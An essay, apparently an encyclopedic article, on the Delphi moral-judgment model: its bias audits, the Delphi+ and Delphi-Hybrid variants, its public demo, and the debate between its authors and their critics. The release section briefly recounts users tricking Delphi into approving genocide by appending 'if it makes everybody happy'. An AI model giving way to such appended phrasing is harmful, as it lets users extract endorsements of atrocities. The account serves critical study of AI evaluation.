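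Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudices it had picked up from the crowd workers. They combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as evidence of bias.

Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements. The error rate was 6.1% for identities based on wealth and class, such as homeless people, 3.0% for continents of origin, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should have* a right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the failures may therefore not be prejudice. A model could reject the claim that homeless people have a certain right because they are often denied it in practice.

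The low rate is only partly reassuring, because the test doesn't measure whether the model judges members of some groups more harshly than others for the same act. People who would never explicitly deny that a group has equal rights may still do this, and so might a model trained on their judgments.

The team then trained a second model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and 78,131 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. The researchers decided which topics needed more correct answers, but the answers still came from crowd workers, who corrected Delphi where they thought it was wrong. The failure rate on the original statements fell to 0.7%, with no real loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank.

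### Delphi inside other systems

Jiang and colleagues also proposed that Delphi could supply moral knowledge to other programs. In one test, they fine-tuned it to detect hate speech using 100 examples from the first round of the DynaHate dataset, whose later rounds are harder. On those later rounds, Delphi's macro F1 was 67.6, compared with 62.3 for Unicorn and 56.1 for T5. They attributed this to Delphi's knowledge of moral norms. But the Norm Bank also contains thousands of social media posts that people had marked as offensive or not, and classifying those is similar to detecting hate speech. The experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

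In the other test, Delphi guided a story generator. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, received the first sentence of a five-sentence story and proposed five candidates for the next. Delphi scored each version of the story by its probability of being morally good minus its probability of being bad. The program usually kept the highest-scoring version and repeated the process for the next sentence. For comparison, the team replaced Delphi with a program that measured only how positive the text sounded.

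Raters found that Delphi's stories showed more care for others (51.3 against 39.3) and had better outcomes for the characters (64.2 against 51.0). The quality of the writing was about the same. Delphi's lead over the other program on loyalty and sanctity was not statistically significant. The experiment used 100 very short stories, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on longer or more realistic text.

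### Release and revisions

AI2 put the demo, Ask Delphi, online on 14 October 2021. It accepted any question and let users mark whether they agreed with the answer, because the team wanted to learn how the public's views compared with the model's. GeekWire reports that the site was intended mainly for researchers but went viral and received 3 million different queries in a few weeks.

Many visitors seem to have thought that AI2 was building a new moral authority. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called this "an irrational response" and compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong, which nobody would expect to make the child an authority. GeekWire partly blamed how AI2 had presented the system. Users also tried to trick Delphi. It classified genocide as wrong, but at first classified it as okay when users added "if it makes everybody happy". In response, the researchers added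 filters to correct the output and disclaimers about the demo's purpose, and AI2 began to change how it reviews public releases.

The 2022 revision of the paper, retitled *Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment*, added Delphi+, the story and hate speech tests, and replies to critics. It also states that people should not use Delphi as an independent moral authority or a source of ethical advice.

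The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 is more careful about whose morality Delphi learned. Jiang and colleagues now describe it as predicting the judgments of "US participants", and specify that these were mainly educated, white crowd workers. They released the code and models publicly, and researchers can request the Norm Bank through a form.

The main technical addition is Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi with written rules. It splits a situation into parts, rephrases it in several ways, and collects Delphi's judgment on each version. It then adds judgments from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Many of these judgments conflict, so the system looks for the best set to keep by maximizing

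Σ_i w_i·x_i + Σ_(i,j) x_ij, with x_ij ≤ 2 − x_i − x_j

Each x_i is 1 if the system keeps judgment i and 0 if not, and w_i is that judgment's weight. The second sum covers pairs of judgments that contradict each other, and x_ij can be 1 only if the system drops at least one judgment in the pair. Delphi's judgments on the whole situation have weight 3, and all others have weight 1.

Suppose Delphi answers "okay" to a question and four rules give "bad". Keeping only Delphi's answer scores 7 (3 for the answer and 4 for the resolved conflicts). Keeping all five judgments resolves no conflicts and also scores 7 (3 for Delphi's answer and 4 for the rule-based judgments). Keeping only the four rule-based judgments scores 8 (4 for the judgments and 4 for the resolved conflicts), so the system drops Delphi's answer and returns "bad". Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which rules produced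 it and change them, which is not possible with Delphi alone.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's principles to show that the method works, not to endorse them. Their test is still descriptive, because five people judged each difficult query and the majority's answer counted as correct. A rule that rightly overruled a mistaken majority would therefore have lowered the score.

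## Objections to Delphi and its authors' replies

Delphi drew criticism within days of its launch. About three weeks after the demo opened, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the Delphi paper. A later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), extended the criticism to every program that generates moral judgments from text. Jiang and colleagues, not Lourie, replied to the first version in the 2022 revision of the Delphi paper, and added to their defence in 2025.

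### Whether a verdict prescribes

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi makes normative judgments, although its makers call it descriptive. They reason that calling an act wrong ranks a world without it above a world with it, which is a claim about how things ought to be. A descriptive study would measure what some population believes, and its authors would justify the method by comparing it with surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments. Delphi instead takes an act that may be new and returns a verdict on it. The critics also note that Jiang and colleagues had called the Norm Bank a moral textbook for machines, which a system that only describes people's views would not need.

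Jiang and colleagues reply that "normative" has two meanings. In philosophy it means "prescriptive", but social scientists also use it for whatever most people in a population do or think. Delphi reports norms in the second sense, much as the World Values Survey has published the most common moral views in each country since 1981 without endorsing them. Getting from "most people think this is wrong" to "this is wrong" requires a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer.

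The comparison to a survey fits what the researchers intended better than what Delphi produces. A survey reports who was asked and what share agreed, whereas Delphi just returns "it's wrong". Delphi's answers have the form of the researchers' own example of a prescriptive statement, "abandoning babies is bad", rather than their descriptive example, "people think abandoning babies is bad".

Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that giving a moral judgment is normative in every context. A quiz contestant asked what a strict grandmother would say about tattoos can answer "it's disgraceful" without condemning them, as long as the audience knows whose view it is hearing. A clearly labelled report may still influence people, as the forum's votes did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but an opinion poll can also sway voters without telling them how to vote. The objection therefore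 applies more to Delphi's wording and presentation than to predicting moral judgments, and it mostly doesn't apply to models that report vote shares, as the Scruples models do.

The 2025 article only partly fixes how Delphi was presented. Jiang and colleagues now say that they release the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgments. But they say that AI systems need explicit teaching from moral textbooks, and they leave open whether a successor to Delphi might give people ethical advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats a complaint that still seems fair, that the team blurred the line between describing and prescribing by presenting Delphi as a future source of moral judgment.

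### Majorities, consistency and Rawls

Talat and colleagues object that averaging moral judgments is unlike averaging a crowd's guesses about the weight of an ox. The average guess can be very close to the truth, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Moral questions can't be settled by measurement, and the average opinion tends to favour the status quo. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those prejudices. The critics call this approach "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back. Slavery and the persecution of gay people lost support because dissenters argued against them, but for most of the time they were arguing, a model of average opinion would have reproduced the majority's view.

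Jiang and colleagues use almost the same analogy for the opposite purpose. They suggest that people who believe in objective moral truth could see pooled judgments as similar to pooled guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, while others could see them as the raw material from which humans construct morality. They don't take a side. But pooling only helps if people's errors are largely independent and don't all lean the same way. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and asking more people lowers that figure further.

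Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgments can't add up to a consistent moral view. In their view, diversity is a virtue in a description of what people think, but a system of norms based on diverse judgments would in effect contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues call this a philosophical mistake, because a finished moral theory has to be consistent but its starting points don't. Moral philosophers begin with conflicting intuitions, just as scientists begin with conflicting measurements. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts from such intuitions and revises judgments and principles in light of each other.

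This is a good answer to the claim that conflicting inputs make consistency impossible, but it doesn't show that Delphi achieves consistency. The authors admit that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way such theories require. Fine-tuning pushes the network towards the answers in its training data, without anyone or anything comparing two judgments and rejecting one.

The original Delphi implemented only the first half of Rawls's method. Jiang and colleagues concede in 2025 that it "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium". Delphi+ doesn't add the second half, because crowd workers still provided the answers. Delphi-Hybrid comes closer, since its written rules can override the crowd's judgments, but its designers fixed those rules in advance. The system may set aside a rule's verdict in one case, but it never rewrites a rule that keeps giving unacceptable results. A person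 would have to revise the rule to complete the equilibrium.

In the Carnegie Council interview *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen complains that the first Delphi paper dismissed top-down methods and ignored hybrids, which he and others had recommended since 2000. The Delphi team accepted much of this criticism in later papers. By 2022 the team had also added a philosopher, Regina Rini, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint that computer scientists were working on ethics alone.

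Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, also argues for top-down principles, on the grounds that a purely descriptive system has correct moral beliefs only if it happens to receive good data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay received bad data from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. Olson wants systems to justify what they learn by tracing it back to basic principles, such as the worth of a human being, and to reject norms that conflict with those principles.

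Olson also proposes a test in which researchers train a system on ordinary judgments and then on the same judgments with the verdicts reversed. A system with a moral foundation should change its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, but not about hitting people with a bat. Olson did not run the test on Delphi, but a network trained the way Delphi was would very probably fail, because its answers would follow the reversed verdicts in both cases.

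The obvious objection is that the basic principles depend on luck too, since some programmer has to choose them. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of one society. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Trolls can't corrupt a system that no data can change, but the system will also keep any wrong principle its designers chose.

### Missing context and judgments that aren't moral

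Talat and colleagues object that Delphi lumps medical and religious advice together with ethics. It classifies drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is sensible health advice, and returns "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee as a Mormon and for drinking coffee while pregnant. Even "should I do my homework?" may be a question about what the asker wants, what would serve the asker's goals or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues count only the last as ethical.

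In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues defend the broad collection by citing psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. This may justify including table manners, but it doesn't justify including allergies. It also conflicts with Olson's proposal, because without such a line nobody can say which of a system's beliefs ought to persist after training on the reversed data.

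Delphi's authors set out to describe people's moral judgments, but the model often failed to predict that people treat some odd behaviour as harmless. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır gave Delphi 16 descriptions of unconventional acts, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated such acts 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi classified 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as discretionary.

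Short descriptions also leave out much of what people use to make moral judgments. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Delphi's users can add details, and Delphi did well when its authors tested this with their own examples, but users have to know which details matter.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested how sensitive a similar model was to small details. The model was a classifier trained on Moral Stories, one of the Norm Bank's sources. Fitzgerald changed a few words, often only three to five, in each of 333 entries so that the correct verdict reversed. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. Since every correct answer had changed, a model that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero, so this one apparently responded correctly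 to about half of them. In another version, Fitzgerald kept the events the same but described them in approving or disapproving language, and accuracy fell to 77%. One person wrote the edits and decided the new answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. It suggests that high accuracy on a dataset's own test items is a poor guide to accuracy on slightly different situations.

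### Wording and whose views Delphi learned

Delphi's answer was "reasonable" for spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, "okay" for $15,000 or $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. Allen and Brett Karlan, who report these answers in a critique for the Carnegie Council, remark that poorer parents may feel that Delphi favours the rich. The explanation may simply be that the amounts had little effect on these answers, since Delphi handled numbers badly in general, as its answers about drum practice showed.

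Other answers depended on a single word or phrase. The first version of the demo returned a negative judgment on mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, though an update corrected this error. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi rated becoming a robot as "bad" but becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues report that it rated torturing a cat in secret as "cruel" but torturing one "if others don't see it" as "okay".

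Any one of Delphi's answers may depend on the exact wording of the question, so Fraser and colleagues looked for patterns across many answers. They adapted three psychological questionnaires about morality. The first measures whether people judge acts right or wrong for reasons of personal autonomy, community or religion. The second measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism: the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the belief that harming some people is acceptable for the greater good. For the first questionnaire, they turned each item into ten prompts and averaged the results to reduce the effect of wording.

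Delphi's answers put autonomy first, then religion, then community. On a second questionnaire, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Its answers agreed with every statement about equal welfare and with none that justified harm for a greater good. Earlier research had linked most of this pattern to young, liberal, educated Westerners, who also seem to have supplied most of the training judgments.

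The match is suggestive, but the evidence is indirect. Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published findings about groups, not with answers from the people who labelled its data, and nobody had recorded those people's politics. Delphi also agreed with every original statement in part of the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to score how reliably it rejected mildly opposing statements.

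Delphi's answers to longer stories fitted the pattern less well. It approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five, although it had rejected harm for a greater good. It also condemned all five disgusting but harmless acts it was given, such as a family eating its dead dog, although people who put autonomy first tend not to condemn such acts.

Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared Delphi with Americans' actual opinions. The data came from ISideWith, a website that recommends parties and candidates to users on the basis of their answers to political questions. Rystrøm turned the questions on social issues into statements, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase them, and recorded the probabilities that Delphi gave to "yes", "no" and "neutral". For a question with two answers, the measure of public disagreement was

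C = 4p(1 − p)

where p is the share of users who said yes. C is 1 when opinion splits evenly and 0.36 when it splits 90 to 10. If Delphi had learned where Americans disagree, it should have been less certain when C was high. Rystrøm found no relation. Delphi was usually confident, whether or not the public was divided.

Rystrøm then measured how closely Delphi's probability of "yes" matched the share of each party's supporters who said yes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Delphi scored 0.11 higher for Democrats than for ISideWith's users overall, and 0.14 lower for Republicans. The site's users aren't representative of the country, and Delphi had learned to give verdicts rather than estimate vote shares. Even so, the result agrees with what Fraser and colleagues found by a different method.

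Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi reflects a narrow group, but argue that some views must be left out because no system can represent every viewpoint at once. That is true of a system that gives one verdict per question, as abortion shows. An early version of the demo called aborting a baby "murder", and an updated one called it "acceptable". In a 2021 poll cited by Fraser and colleagues, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal in all or most, so neither verdict describes that population. A system could report the split instead, and Fraser and colleagues mention the Scruples approach as one way to do so.

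In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues add that people's moral systems have more in common than their disagreements suggest. They cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy, and hope that AI systems could learn these moral universals. Perhaps they could, but American crowdworkers were already least likely to give Delphi misleading judgments about universals.

### Authority without accountability

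Talat and colleagues would consider Delphi unsafe even if it matched public opinion every time, because it can't answer for its judgments. The crowd workers could in principle defend their own opinions, but Delphi recombines those opinions into verdicts on cases the workers never saw. If a company built such a model into a larger product, the people affected would struggle to find out which moral judgment had counted against them, let alone contest it. The critics would prefer AI to have safety features that work without any understanding of ethics, as a car's seat belts do.

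Jiang and colleagues reply that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences when they screen job applicants or drive cars. These systems are too fast, too complex and too numerous for regulation and human supervision to catch every harm. A model of people's norms could add a check, for instance by alerting a person when someone uses a system to call for violence. The authors want humans to decide whether and how to apply such a model, and support laws against misuse.

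They are right that leaving Delphi unbuilt would not keep moral choices out of machines, but this doesn't show that those machines need a general moral judge. A company that screens applicants can test its software for discrimination, and its managers can answer for the result. Delphi's output for a one-line description of the hiring decision would add little. Public opinion can also be a poor guide to what a machine should do. Fraser and colleagues cite an online experiment in which participants tended to prefer that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes.

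The seat-belt comparison has its own weakness, because a seat belt guards against one known danger, while a program that accepts any request will encounter situations nobody listed in advance. Some general ability to predict what people would object to seems useful for such a program, provided an identifiable person or organisation is responsible for how the program uses it.

The launch gave the critics better evidence than the theory did. Allen and Karlan argue in their Carnegie Council critique that anyone who remembered Tay should have expected the public to provoke offensive answers. AI2 added disclaimers and soon made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything. Such warnings help, but people who aren't trying to break the system may never see its flaws, and so may trust it too much. Allen also got Delphi to call the release of a system like itself unacceptable. This proves little,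 because Delphi's answers change so easily with the wording.

### The 2023 exchange

In December 2023, two of the opponents, Jiang and Talat, shared a session at a workshop in Singapore. In *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023), each described how the dispute had affected their research.

Jiang now argued that current AI methods "wash out variation". Suppose one person thinks it is wrong to lie to protect a friend's feelings and another thinks it is right. Their average is neutral, and so is the average of two people who don't care whether someone wears a blue shirt, but only the first case is a moral conflict. Jiang was speaking of AI systems in general, but the criticism fits Delphi and is close to what Talat and colleagues had said about averages.

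Jiang presented a newer system, Kaleido, as a partial remedy. Given an act, it lists relevant values, rights and duties and estimates whether each supports or opposes the act. For the lie, honesty counts against it and the friend's well-being counts in favour. Kaleido learned from examples GPT-4 wrote, so it may have picked up that model's biases, although human reviewers judged 91% of the examples correct.

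Talat's concessions were about how the dispute was conducted. Talat had considered dropping the response whenever the online argument died down, had tried not to be too harsh, and listed "a lot of hurt feelings" among the outcomes. In the slides, Talat withdrew none of the objections. Kaleido partly meets one of them, since its stated goal is not to output a judgment at all. But someone still has to decide how much honesty should count against a friend's feelings and take responsibility for that decision.
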